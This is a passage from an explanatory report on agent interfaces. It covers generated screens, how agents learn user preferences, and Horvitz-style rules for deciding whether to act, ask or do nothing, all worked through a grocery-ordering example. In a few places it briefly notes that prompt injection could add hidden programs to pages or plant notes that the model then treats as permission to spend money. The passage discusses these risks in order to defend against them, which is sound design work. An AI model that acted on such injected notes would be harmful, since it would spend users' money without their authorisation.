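| Security | Known code, or a sandbox for another company's | No code from the agent | New code each time, so it needs a sandbox |
| User's input | Returns as a chosen value | Returns as a named action with data | Stays in the page unless the developer adds a channel |

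For an agent that handles money, the catalogue is usually the best compromise. It can accommodate an unusual combination of sold-out items, and it prevents a prompt injection from adding a hidden program to the page. Developers can also combine the methods. Google's *A2UI + MCP Apps* recommends building standard elements from the app's own parts and keeping the sandboxed frame for complicated, highly tailored features. A grocery app might use ordinary buttons for the substitutes and a frame for the shop's delivery map.

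### Do people like the results?

To test whole-page generation, Google Research randomly sampled 100 requests from LMArena, a website where the public compares AI models, and left out eight. For each of the others, the researchers collected up to five answers: the generated page, the model's answer in plain text, a text answer from the model with headings and lists, the top Google result, and a website that a human expert had built for that request. Two raters compared each pair of answers side by side, and each picked one or neither.

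Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026), in *Generative UI*, report these results. The last column is the remainder, in which raters had no preference.

| Generated page against | Generated page won | Alternative won | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-built website | 35.3% | 50.0% | 14.7% |
| Formatted text | 82.8% | 13.9% | 3.3% |
| Top search result | 90.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Plain text | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% |

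The lead over formatted text is far too large to be due to chance, and it was larger still, at 90.5%, on a separate set of information-seeking requests. The comparison with the experts is closer. With 92 requests and two raters, the experts won about 92 judgements and the system about 65. Google's statement that its pages are at least comparable in half of cases is correct, with ties counted in the system's favour. The experts were freelance web developers whom Google hired online to work to a fixed brief and encouraged to use AI tools. A design team with months to refine one product would be harder to beat.

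The quality of the model matters a great deal. On the LMArena requests, 60% of the pages from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash contained errors, while none of the pages from Gemini 3 or the 2.5 models tested did. Careful instructions also helped. The full version produced the best results, but with its statement of design philosophy and the matching examples removed, it did worse than a minimal version. Leviathan and colleagues still report occasional code errors, and the blog post also mentions occasional factual inaccuracies.

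The test did not account for speed, because raters saw only finished pages generated beforehand. A page could take a minute or two to generate, and someone with a quick question might well prefer a few lines of text right away. Showing the page as the model writes it cuts the wait by about half. The delay matters less for recurring work. Maya's agent could build the page on Thursday before messaging her, though it would need to refresh the stock and prices when she opened it.

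The bigger limitation is that raters chose the answer they liked, so they could easily have preferred an attractive page that left out a peanut warning. They didn't have to buy anything, catch a wrong price or remember what they had read, so the test didn't measure whether people finish tasks better or act more safely with generated pages.

### Planning the screen before coding it

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Stanford University that aims to improve the pages by making the model plan first. The model first writes down the user's goal and the features the interface needs. It then plans at two levels. It maps the views a person might move through, for example from a home page to a tutorial to a simulation. It also describes how each part behaves using a finite state machine, a standard way to specify something that is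 always in exactly one of several states.

The formal definition is $M = (S, E, \delta, s_0)$. $S$ is the set of possible states, $E$ is the set of user actions, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $\delta$ is the rule that gives the next state for each state and action. A pop-up window might have the states "open" and "closed", start closed, and open when someone clicks a button. Writing out the behaviour this way makes the model less likely to produce a button that does nothing.

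The model turns the plan into code using a library of common elements, such as maps and charts, and examples from the web. A language model then writes a scoring guide for this particular request and uses it to score several versions of the interface from 0 to 100. The model receives the best version and its evaluation and tries again, until a version reaches 90 points or five rounds have passed. This must take far longer than writing one page, so Maya would be unlikely to wait for it when she only needs to choose milk.

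Chen and colleagues tested the system on 100 requests that a language model had written across ten subjects. Three paid raters compared each pair of answers, and the majority decided. The generated interfaces beat text answers from Claude 3.7, the model behind the system, by 84% to 12%. They beat text from OpenAI's GPT-4o by only 69% to 30%, so part of the first result seems to reflect weak text from Claude. In about a quarter of cases, Claude had also produced an interactive attachment. The researchers deleted these attachments to make the comparison with other chatbots fair, and some of the remaining text may have made less sense without them.

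Planning and refinement together did help. The full system beat pages the same model made when simply asked to solve the problem with an interface, by 75% to 17%. The structured plan alone contributed little. Using it instead of a plain-language plan in a simpler version of the system raised that version's share of wins from 13% to 17%.

Raters chose the generated interface for 93.8% of requests about data analysis and 87.5% of those about business strategy, but only half of those about advanced machine learning, where a written explanation often worked just as well. They also chose it more often for detailed requests (80%) than for short ones (73%). One rater who preferred text found the interface a "somewhat complex and unfamiliar app", while most people already know how a chatbot works.

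Raters also judged the generated interfaces more efficient than Claude's text, by 81% to 14%. These were opinions, since nobody timed the raters doing a task.

*Software as Content* (Xie and Xie, 2026) summarises an experiment that measured people's performance with GenerativeGUI, a system that adds new buttons and fields at each turn of a chat to clarify what the user wants. People completed tasks faster and with less mental effort than by text alone, but the interface could make them less effective when it offered too few options. Typing lets people ask for things the designer didn't expect, but when shown three buttons they tend to press one. If Maya would rather leave the milk out but the screen offers only a choice of two brands, she will probably end up buying milk. Every set of generated choices should therefore include "none of these" and a place to type.

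### The case for screens that stay put

A generated interface adapts to the task, but its user has to read each new version carefully. Maya can check out in her shop's app almost without looking because the button is where it was last week. She also knows where the app puts delivery fees and what a crossed-out price means. If her agent builds a different page every Thursday, she has to work these things out again each week.

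Researchers were measuring this drawback long before language models. In *Dynamic versus static menus* (1989), Jeffrey Mitchell and Ben Shneiderman gave 63 people tasks with two kinds of menu, one that kept its items in a fixed order and one that moved the most frequently chosen items to the top. In the first set of tasks, people with the moving menu were slower. In the second set, the type of menu made no difference, but 81% of participants still preferred the fixed one.

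Andrew Sears and Shneiderman found a better arrangement in *Split Menus* (1994). They put a few popular items in a separate section at the top and left the others in their usual order below. In two studies of people using the menus at work, selection times fell by 17% to 58%. In *A comparison of static, adaptive, and adaptable menus* (2004), Leah Findlater and Joanna McGrenere examined who should control the top section. Their 27 participants were slower when the software kept changing it than when it stayed the same, and most preferred the version they could arrange themselves.

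These experiments involved commands that people used repeatedly, so the findings apply much more strongly to recurring tasks than to one-off ones. A chart that explains one bank statement has no earlier version to remember, so nothing is lost if it looks new. Maya's page of substitutes should keep the price, the size and the "none of these" button in the same places each week and change only the products. If the agent notices that she always checks the price per litre, it can offer to add it.

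Xie and Xie propose a similar approach, called Software as Content, in which agents keep the applications they generate and revise them over time. In an ordinary chat, a useful table soon scrolls out of sight, and the user has to describe any change in words. In their system, the application stays open. Its filters and buttons send instructions to the agent, and the results appear in the same application. Depending on the request, the agent may refine a detail, add a section or rebuild the layout. The user can type anything the buttons don't cover into a text box. With this approach, Maya would have her own small grocery tool after a few months.

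Xie and Xie tried the system on sample tasks of selecting, exploring and carrying out actions, and identified cases where plain language works better. Their demonstration shows that the idea is workable, but long-term use would test it better. An application that constantly specialises could repeat the mistake of the moving menu, so users would need a way to freeze the layout and restore an earlier version.

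Some people who build these interfaces doubt that they are worth the trouble. A developer who had put several into real products found that they were rarely more helpful than well-formatted text. The novelty of an animation wore off, and users went back to whatever was most useful, such as a few lines of code they could copy. Date pickers also disappointed, because writing "make it next Tuesday" was easier than clicking through a calendar. The developer now asks whether an interface helps the user steer the model, for example by pointing to the step where it went wrong.

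This is one person's experience, without figures, but it comes from real use, unlike the preference tests. It also helps explain Wang and Tian's restaurant example. Their customer had already given the day and time, so a chatbot that understood the first message wouldn't have needed a date picker. A picker is useful when the user doesn't yet know when to book, for instance because she needs to see which evenings are free.

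OpenAI seems to have met the same problem. According to kv.by's *OpenAI представила обновление Intelligent UI для ChatGPT*, product manager Aarush Selvan said the company's designers had to work out when charts and buttons help and when they overload an answer. Users can ask ChatGPT to use fewer of these elements.

### Unreliable code and missing access

Pages that an agent writes as code vary more than an app designer would accept. In *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI*, Sawicki, Leś and colleagues (2026) had three models from early 2025 each produce three versions of a support chat, a technicians' panel and a managers' dashboard. Three experts scored the 27 results without knowing which model had made them. They found the layouts sound, but some buttons did nothing and accessibility was often poor. From the same request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced chat screens that scored 74%,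 62% and 39%. Current models are much better, so these scores are a poor guide to what they can do, but a user who gets a new page each week should still expect some variation.

Accessibility has remained a weak point in Google's nightly tests, in which coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build web features and a browser checks the results. Search Engine Journal's *Google Releases Modern Web Guidance 1.0 For AI Coding Agents* reports that in early November 2026 the agents passed 56% of the checks by themselves and 88% with Google's free guidance. The checks cover the kinds of things the guidance teaches, which inflates the second figure, and a consumer product may have better instructions than a coding agent working by itself.

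Catalogues help with accessibility because a company can test its button once with a screen reader and then use it on every screen. A2UI also lets the agent attach a spoken label and description to each part, and mark which changes a screen reader should announce. The label can still be wrong or useless, but the user can at least reach the button.

### What a tidy screen leaves out

Even with these safeguards, a screen can mislead the user. Suppose the shop has eleven kinds of milk in stock and Maya's page shows two. Both names and prices are correct, and every part of the page comes from the approved catalogue, but she can't tell that the cheapest carton is missing. In a chat, she might ask what else there is, but a neat page with two buttons looks like the whole selection.

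The order of the options can mislead her too. People in a hurry often take the first acceptable item, so a page that lists the most expensive brand first will sell more of it. A label such as "best match" strengthens the effect, and Maya can't tell from it what the milk matches. The agent may mislead her unintentionally, for example by reading only the first page of search results, or by dropping own-brand products because she once complained about own-brand coffee.

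Interactive tools can hide their assumptions in the same way. kv.by describes a demonstration of Intelligent UI in which ChatGPT built a calculator that used income and expenses to work out what share of after-tax pay various flats in San Francisco would take. Any such calculator needs an assumption about tax. If that assumption is wrong and the page doesn't show it, a user can keep adjusting the sliders and feel well informed by wrong results.

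So far the companies have mostly avoided the harder cases. In October, Search Engine Journal found that none of the examples in Google's and OpenAI's announcements showed a shop's products or a hotel's rooms in a generated interface. The examples relied on information already in the model. Maya's page of substitutes would need live stock and prices from the shop, where an omission costs money.

A2UI partly solves this problem. The agent can send a template for one row, which the app repeats for every item in a list, so the agent doesn't have to name each product. If the list comes directly from the shop's search results, the model decides how a row looks but not which products appear, and it can't miscopy a price. Somebody still has to write the search, and the shop can arrange its results as it likes.

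Eleven kinds of milk are too many to compare on a Thursday evening, so it helps to show Maya only a few. The page should say how they were chosen, for example "2 of 11 in stock, closest in size and fat content to your usual", and let her sort by price and open the full list in the shop. The app should count and sort the products from the shop's data rather than leave this to the model, because a model that overlooked nine of them could also report that there were only two.

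## How does an agent know what its user wants?

To put the milk closest to Maya's usual at the top of a page of substitutes, the agent needs a preference profile that records what she usually buys. Four kinds of evidence go into that profile. Maya states some preferences outright, such as no peanuts. Her choices reveal others, such as when she picks the same yoghurt nine weeks in a row. She also corrects the agent, for example by swapping a large bag of rice for a small one. Her connected accounts contain further clues, such as a school trip in the calendar.

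### From a remark to a decision

Suppose Maya mentions in March that the family is trying to eat less meat. A model condenses the remark into a note, and the harness saves it with the date. Instinct keeps similar running notes from its conversations with a user, according to Hindustan Times. When the Thursday run starts, the harness selects notes for the model to read. It can include all of them if the profile is short, or search for those closest in meaning to the task if it is long. The model then weighs the notes against Maya's instruction and puts lentils in the basket instead of mince.

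Some systems keep rewriting a single summary. In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe this process as $M_i = f(C_i, M_{i-1})$, where the model $f$ combines the latest batch of conversation $C_i$ with the old summary $M_{i-1}$ to produce the new summary $M_i$. They capped the summary at 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or roughly 1,500 words, which Maya could read in a few minutes. But the model never returns to the old conversations, so it can't recover anything it leaves out.

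Each step can fail in its own way:

| Step | What goes wrong | In Maya's order |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A one-off choice becomes a habit | She buys three cakes for a party, and the agent starts adding cake every week |
| Update | An old preference stays in force | The agent buys lunches for a child who has left for college |
| Retrieve | The search misses a relevant note | Her father's medicine rules out grapefruit, but a search for "breakfast" doesn't find the note |
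| Decide | A true preference ends up in the wrong situation | She orders dinner for a sick neighbour, and the agent picks the hot curry her own family likes |

### Telling a habit from a one-off

In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had to separate habits from one-off actions to build a test for personal agents. The team, some of whom work at Meta, started with more than a million records of social media activity. For privacy, the dataset's makers had pooled the histories of about ten similar people at a time and drawn artificial users from each pool. Nearly 64% of the records showed only that someone had skipped a post. A skip can mean dislike, but the person may just have been busy, so the researchers counted skips only when many similar ones came close together.

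For every other action, a model suggested up to three preferences that might explain it, and the researchers kept those that the rest of the history supported. A deliberate action, such as a like or a save, counted for one point, and a passive one, such as watching most of a video, for half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points if the evidence was deliberate and 50 if it was passive. A short-term interest, such as an upcoming trip, needed only three points because the user has less time to act on it.

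The researchers chose these thresholds by trial and error for this dataset, and they would work poorly for groceries. The average user in the data produced more than 130 records a day. Maya places one order a week, so the agent would need 20 weeks to establish which yoghurt she likes. The principles are still useful. A deliberate choice should count for more than a passive one, a short-term interest should expire, and three cakes in one order should count as one piece of evidence.

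### Learning from corrections

A correction is good evidence because it shows both what the agent did and what the user wanted instead. Users also make corrections anyway, so learning from them takes no extra effort. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, developed this idea for writing assistants. Their framework is called PRELUDE, and the method that puts it into practice is CIPHER. It works as follows:

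1. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents and the preferences it noted for them.
2. It combines these into one description, such as "brief, with bullet points", and the model writes a draft to match.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the user changed very little, CIPHER stores the description it used. Otherwise, a model writes a new description that would explain the edits, and CIPHER stores that.

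The goal is to minimise the total editing across $T$ documents, $\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta(y_t, y'_t)$, where $\Delta(y_t, y'_t)$ is the smallest number of tokens the user would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft $y_t$ into the edited version $y'_t$.

Across 200 documents, the best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. GPT-4 simulated the user in these trials, with fixed preferences for each kind of document, such as informal emails to friends and structured reports to superiors, whereas real people are less consistent. In a small check, seven people compared summaries. They preferred CIPHER's summary to its closest rival's in 73% of comparisons, but preferred it to one from an assistant given the true preferences in only about a quarter.

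Two of the simpler methods learned a single profile for all documents, and their summaries needed 20% and 35% more editing than summaries produced with no learning at all. A personal agent that blends Maya's taste in family dinners with her taste in gifts could likewise do worse than one with no profile.

Grocery edits also reveal less than edits to a text. Maya may have swapped the rice because the small bag was on offer, the cupboard was full, or one fewer person now eats at home, and each reason implies a different order next week.

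### Do models remember and follow preferences?

The earliest of the main tests, PrefEval, checks whether a model acts on a preference the user stated earlier. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 1,000 preferences with a question whose obvious answer would violate it. For example, a user says they dislike jazz and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans. After ten exchanges on other subjects, most of the 2024 models tested followed the preference less than 10% of the time.

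The models often had the information but failed to use it. On restaurant questions, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91%. After 300 exchanges, Gemini scored 5% with the same reminder, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 98%. Reminders also made models more likely to invent preferences.

Current models handle long conversations much better, but researchers have made the tests harder. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, a test in which simulated users change over up to 60 conversations. One user loves pizza, then discovers a gluten allergy. The best models of early 2025 picked the right reply out of four about half the time. They scored 60–70% on recalling facts and tracking changes, but only 30–50% when they had to apply the user's latest situation to a new request.

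PersonaMem-v2 made most of the preferences implicit. For instance, a user might ask for help polishing an email that mentions where they like to eat. OpenAI's 2025 models scored 37–48%, and a small model that Jiang and colleagues trained to maintain the 2,000-token summary scored 55%. Scores fell when a preference had changed, when it contradicted a stereotype about the user, and when it belonged to someone else, such as a friend whose message the user had pasted in.

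PersonaMem-v3 added simulated posts, private messages and calendars, along with tasks such as replying to a friend. The best overall score was 53.7%, from Claude Opus 4.8, with two versions of GPT-5.5 less than a point behind. On questions about changed preferences, scores ranged from 57% to 80%. GPT-5.5 reached 80% with a short written summary, which took about 5,000 tokens per request instead of more than 400,000 for the full history. However, when users wanted to find a post they only vaguely remembered, the summary reduced GPT-5.5's score from 49% to 6%. A short profile therefore needs links back to the original records.

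*DynamicMem* (2026) focuses on outdated preferences. It checks a system's information about a simulated user at five quarterly points and gives credit only if the system has replaced the old preference with the new one.

Current models have the most trouble setting aside a preference that is still true but shouldn't affect the answer. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same preference and request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. The model picks from four replies in one version of the test and writes its own in the other. The table shows how often five of the eight models tested got both situations in a pair right.

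| Model | Picking a reply | Writing a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% |

In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market. When the user's prepaid wristband has only enough credit for coffee from the self-service urn, Claude Opus 5 picks the reply that recommends the urn, but when it writes its own answer, it tells the user to skip it and go to another shop later.

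A devoted coffee drinker might agree with that advice, so the test may be too strict. It also leaves out answers that cover both possibilities, such as one drink if the user is alone and another with company. Such an answer can be a good reply in a chat, but an agent placing an order has to choose one drink. Even so, all eight models applied the preference in both situations in most pairs (71% to 92%).

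Better retrieval wouldn't fix this, since the preference is relevant to the request in both situations. When Lu and colleagues told models that a preference can be true but not apply, GPT-6 Astra's score for written replies rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. But in the multiple-choice version, seven of the eight models given this instruction also used preferences less often when they did apply.

### Asking and inferring

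Asking produces the clearest evidence, but it takes up the user's time, and nobody can list everything they care about. Inference takes no effort from Maya unless the agent guesses wrong. The agent should ask about anything that is dangerous to get wrong or impossible to observe, and infer what she can easily correct. It can safely infer bag sizes, but it should ask about allergies, because a year of orders without peanuts looks the same whether a child is allergic or nobody likes them.

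The agent can also infer a preference and then check it with the user. After Maya has swapped the rice three times, it can ask whether to order the small bag from now on, and a single tap turns its guess into a stated preference. TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* describes a similar exchange. The reviewer had copied Gemini's summary of him into Muse. According to the summary, he was planning two weeks in Portugal, but a recent email mentioned Italy. Muse pointed out the conflict, and he confirmed that the Portugal plan was out of date.

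An agent should also ask when it has no evidence at all. When the same reviewer wanted directions from home, Muse didn't have his address and asked for it, where other systems might have made one up. On PersonaMem-v3 tasks that depend on a fact the user never shared, scores ranged from 47% to 89%.

### Eighteen weeks out of twenty

Suppose Maya has accepted the usual order unchanged in 18 of the past 20 weeks, and the agent needs to estimate the chance that she wants it next week. A simple method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every acceptance rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the first order. After $s$ acceptances in $n$ weeks, the estimate is

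$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} = \frac{18+1}{20+2} = \frac{19}{22} \approx 0.86.$$

The formula adds one accepted order and one changed order to Maya's actual record, which keeps the estimate from reaching 100% after a few weeks in which she changes nothing. Twenty weeks is still limited evidence, and under the same assumptions her true rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 70% and 97%.

A bigger problem is that the formula treats all weeks alike. Suppose the family was on holiday in both of the weeks when Maya changed the order. The estimate is then 19/20, or 0.95, for a week at home and 1/4, or 0.25, for a week away. Since 0.86 is wrong for both, the agent should check the calendar to see which kind of week is coming and use the estimate for that kind.

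When Maya has a guest, she still wants everything in her usual order, but it no longer feeds everyone, and the guest may not eat meat. So even if the agent knows she very likely wants the usual items, they may not be enough.

The formula ignores when the changes happened, so changes in weeks 3 and 9 produce the same 0.86 as changes in weeks 19 and 20, although two in a row at the end suggest that something is different. Counting only the last four weeks would give 3/6, or 0.5, in the second case, but a window that short would react too strongly to a single holiday. If Maya tells the agent that the family has gone vegan, most of the order history becomes irrelevant, and the agent should stop relying on it immediately instead of waiting for new orders to change the result.

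Whether 0.86 is high enough to order without asking depends on what a mistake would cost.

### Preferences that the agent helps to create

The estimate also assumes that Maya wants every order she accepts, when she may not have looked at it. Suppose her usual milk sells out and the agent substitutes the shop's own brand. She accepts it because changing the order is a nuisance. The agent records the acceptance and orders the own brand again the next week. After two months, her profile shows that she accepted the own brand all eight times it was ordered, although she never chose it.

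CIPHER has the same weakness, because it treats a lightly edited draft as confirmation of the preference behind it. That is reasonable for an email, which people usually read before sending, but much less so for a recurring order that nobody opens. An agent could reduce the problem by recording how each choice came about and giving more weight to a product Maya picked from a list than to one she merely accepted. It should give no weight to an order she never opened.

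Even an accurate profile describes only what Maya wanted from the things she has already seen, so it leaves out the preferences that people form only while looking at the options. Gao and colleagues note that users may not be fully aware of their own preferences. If the agent orders the same basket every week, her orders will never show what else she might have liked. The agent should occasionally offer an alternative, marked as a suggestion, and leave the basket unchanged unless she chooses it.

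### Liking a hotel is not permission to book it

Even when the agent can correctly predict what Maya would choose, it still needs her authorisation to act. Suppose she has stayed at the same hotel in Lisbon five times and enjoyed every stay. By the formula above, the chance that she would enjoy a sixth is 6/7, also about 0.86. But the agent still doesn't know whether she wants to go, on which dates, or whether she would rather stay with a friend this time. More stays would improve the prediction, but the agent would still need her permission to spend her money.

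The distinction applies to promises as well as purchases. TechRadar's reviewer let Muse draft a reply to a publicist, and the draft said he wanted to arrange a call or meeting. He preferred to see the details first, so he had Muse remove the offer. Correcting the draft took one more message. If Muse had sent it, he would have had to back out of the offer.

Developers should store permissions outside the profile, in a place the model can't edit. A model writes the profile's notes, and it can misread a remark or be manipulated by a prompt injection. If a note that Maya "is happy for hotels to be booked" counted as permission, one bad summary could cost her several hundred dollars. A preference can safely narrow what the agent may do, but it should never widen it. If Maya avoids peanut butter, the agent shouldn't buy it even though she has allowed it to spend $180 on groceries. It also shouldn't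 exceed that limit because she likes a more expensive cheese.

### Seeing, correcting and deleting the profile

Maya can correct a profile only if she can see it. TechRadar's reviewer found Gemini's summary of him mostly accurate, while Muse had less information about him than he expected. He gave his town instead of his home address, and that was enough to get directions from a nearby main road. Copying a profile between agents saves a lot of explaining, but it also copies the errors, as the Portugal trip shows.

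Meta says that users can tell Muse to forget specific things it has learned, disconnect a service or change its access at any time, and opt out of having their conversations used to train Meta's models. Disconnecting a mailbox stops the agent from reading new messages, but it doesn't necessarily remove notes the agent has already made from old ones. Opting out of training limits what Meta does with the data but doesn't change the agent's own memory.

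An agent can relearn what its user has deleted. If Maya deletes the note about packed lunches but the agent keeps her past orders, it may draw the same conclusion again the following week. Deletion has to cover the summaries and guesses that came from the deleted item, and the agent needs a way to avoid relearning it. It is safer for the harness to remove the entry, so that the model never reads it, than to tell the model to ignore it. In PersonaMem-v3, Jiang and colleagues tested whether models would leave out personal information that the user had ruled out or that would be awkward to raise, and scores ranged from 60% to 83%.

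Users also need to see what an agent has guessed about them. The simulated profiles in PersonaMem-v3 include inferred private worries, for example about health or money, and one of its tasks rewards answers that address such a hidden motive without naming it. That may be tactful, but users can't correct a guess they never see. Profiles may also contain facts about people who never agreed to be in them. Meta advertises that Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions, but those friends have no settings page where they can review or correct what it stores about them.

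A useful entry in Maya's profile would show its source and its age: "Five packed lunches a week. Inferred from orders since January. Last confirmed 14 weeks ago." She would also need buttons beside it to correct it, delete it or mark it as temporary. She might not open the profile often, so the agent should show her old entries when they affect an order, starting with those that cost the most or concern someone's health.

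## When should an agent act silently, ask first, or do nothing?

There is about a 0.86 chance that Maya wants her usual order next week. Before placing it, the agent also has to consider how much a wanted order would benefit her, how much an unwanted one would harm her, and how much a question would bother her. In 1999, two years after Maes and Shneiderman's debates, Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* showed how to use these numbers together to decide whether to act, ask, or do nothing.

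Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, wanted to improve both agents and direct manipulation. He proposed mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the software can take the next step. He thought agents of the time guessed badly at what people wanted, acted at the wrong moment, and took too little account of the consequences of a wrong guess.

### A calendar assistant that could hold back

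His test system, LookOut, ran on top of Microsoft Outlook, an email and calendar program. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, using a text classifier trained on about 500 messages that called for using the calendar and 500 that didn't. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was moderate, LookOut asked whether the user wanted an appointment. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar with the appointment filled in, ready for the user to edit or save.

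Horvitz also tried to make wrong guesses less disruptive. When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of picking a day. A question that got no reply disappeared, though it stayed longer if the user probably wanted help. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before they opened the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut waited longer too.

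He compared the ideal assistant to a courteous butler. He did not report testing whether people got more done with LookOut, but the paper is worth reading for its decision rule.

### Two thresholds

Under the rule, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For Maya's order, let $p$ be the probability that she wants it, $B$ the benefit of a wanted order, $L$ the loss from an unwanted one, and $c$ the cost of asking her. Doing nothing counts as zero. If Maya answers every question correctly, asking gets her the order when she wants it and prevents it when she doesn't. The three options are then worth:

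$$\text{order} = pB - (1-p)L \qquad \text{ask} = pB - c \qquad \text{do nothing} = 0$$

Asking is better than doing nothing when $pB$ is greater than $c$. Ordering is better than asking when $(1-p)L$, the expected loss from an unwanted order, is less than $c$. This gives two thresholds:

$$p_{\text{ask}} = \frac{c}{B} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{act}} = 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose Maya gains 10 from an order she wants, loses 40 from one she doesn't, and loses 2 whenever the agent asks her first. The agent should do nothing if the probability that she wants the order is below $2/10 = 0.2$, ask if it is between 0.2 and $1 - 2/40 = 0.95$, and order without asking if it is above 0.95. At 0.86 it should ask, because the expected value of asking is 6.6, compared with 3 for ordering without asking.

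The benefit of the order doesn't affect the upper threshold, because Maya gets an order she wants whether or not the agent asks first. The usefulness of the groceries therefore doesn't justify skipping the question.

Few people could say how sure an agent should be before it spends their money. LookOut let users enter the value of each outcome or set the two thresholds directly, and neither is easy. It would be more natural to ask Maya how many needless questions she would put up with to avoid one unwanted order. If she says 20, then $L$ is 20 times $c$, and the upper threshold is 0.95.

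### When the order can be cancelled

Now suppose Maya can cancel an unwanted order, with a total loss of 5 from the small fee and the nuisance. The upper threshold falls to $1 - 2/5 = 0.6$, while the lower one stays at 0.2.

| Probability that she wants it | Do nothing | Ask | Order, no cancellation | Order, cancellation costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **0** | −1.0 | −35.0 | −3.5 |
| 0.50 | 0 | **3.0** | −15.0 | 2.5 |
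| 0.86 | 0 | 6.6 | 3.0 | **7.9** |
| 0.97 | 0 | 7.7 | 8.5 | **9.6** |

At 0.86, the agent should now place the order without asking. It has no new information about Maya, but a mistake would do less harm than before. The whole plausible range around its estimate is above 0.6, so the agent should act even if it is fairly unsure of her habits.

Free cancellation helps only if Maya finds out about an unwanted order before the cancellation deadline. If she misses the deadline, she loses 40 instead of 5. At 0.86, the agent should skip the question only if she would catch at least about three-quarters of the unwanted orders in time. The agent should therefore tell her as soon as it has ordered, and say how long she has to cancel.

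The agent can also do part of the job. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that take the initiative, adds a fourth option to Horvitz's three, in which the agent offers a draft or suggestion that the user can reject. For Maya, the agent could fill the basket and leave the payment to her. That saves her most of the work, and she can ignore the basket if she doesn't want the groceries.

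Tang and colleagues also assign a separate value to waiting. An agent that does nothing at six o'clock can still order at nine if the shop accepts orders until ten, and by then Maya may have added a weekend trip to her calendar. Doing nothing risks a large loss only at the deadline. If a missed order would leave the family without food, and that counts as a loss of 15, the lower threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.08, so the agent should ask even when it estimates that she probably doesn't want the order.

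### Where the rule strains

The result is reliable only if the agent's probability is accurate. An agent is well calibrated if, among all the orders it gives a 90% chance, Maya wants about 90%. Suppose it is overconfident and reports 96% for orders she wants only 80% of the time. It will place them without asking, even when she can't cancel. Her gains and losses from those orders will average out to zero, whereas asking would have been worth 6 each time.

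An estimate can also be accurate on average but wrong for each individual week, as Maya's 0.86 is. An agent that relied on it would place the cancellable order even while the family was on holiday, when the chance is only 0.25 and the agent should ask first.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, because the level needs retuning for each task and may ignore what is at stake. Their method estimates how much an answer would improve the decision and compares that with the user's effort in answering, so it helps little if the model misjudges the value of an answer. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. But in a later comparison on customer-service tasks, an adapted version took up slightly more of the user's attention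 than an agent with no limit on questions, and completed slightly less of the work.

Sometimes the agent should hold back for reasons unrelated to what the user probably wants. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes eight such situations. For instance, an agent should ask for a missing detail, but if the instructions contradict each other, it should refuse and explain why. If the price of Maya's usual groceries has risen to $195, no order can satisfy both "our usual groceries" and "under $180". The agent has to tell her about the conflict, even if it is certain that she wants food.

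Rare but severe losses are harder to handle. Suppose the agent considers a substitute granola that might contain peanuts, and Maya rates the harm of an allergic reaction at 10,000. By the formula, the agent may skip a question with a burden of 2 only if the chance of peanuts is below 1 in 5,000. No agent can learn such a small probability from one family's orders, and an error in the estimate could easily reverse the decision. It makes more sense to rule such actions out before comparing the rest. Tang and colleagues do this by restricting the agent to actions that the user has authorised and that stay within a fixed limit on severe risk. In their model, only a verified event, such as the user giving or withdrawing consent, changes what the agent may do.

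The rule also leaves out effects on other people, because Horvitz defined the value of an action as its value to the user. Suppose Maya hasn't decided where to have dinner, and her agent phones three restaurants and books a table at each. She can cancel two of them for free, so she can expect to lose almost nothing, and under the rule the agent should act. But the restaurants may turn away other customers in the meantime. Asking Maya first might not help, because she might approve. The agent has to count the restaurants' losses too, or follow a rule against booking tables it expects to cancel.

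### When questions add up

Some questions disturb the user more than others, although this section has treated them all alike so far. A fifth question in one evening is more annoying than the first, and one that arrives during a meeting is worse than one that arrives while Maya is already looking at her phone. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments from the 2000s in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their work, and people needed time to recover from a badly timed one.

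Horvitz also worked on alert systems that take account of a person's attention. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), these systems weigh how critical a message is and how much harm a delay would do against what the person seems to be doing and how disruptive an interruption would be.

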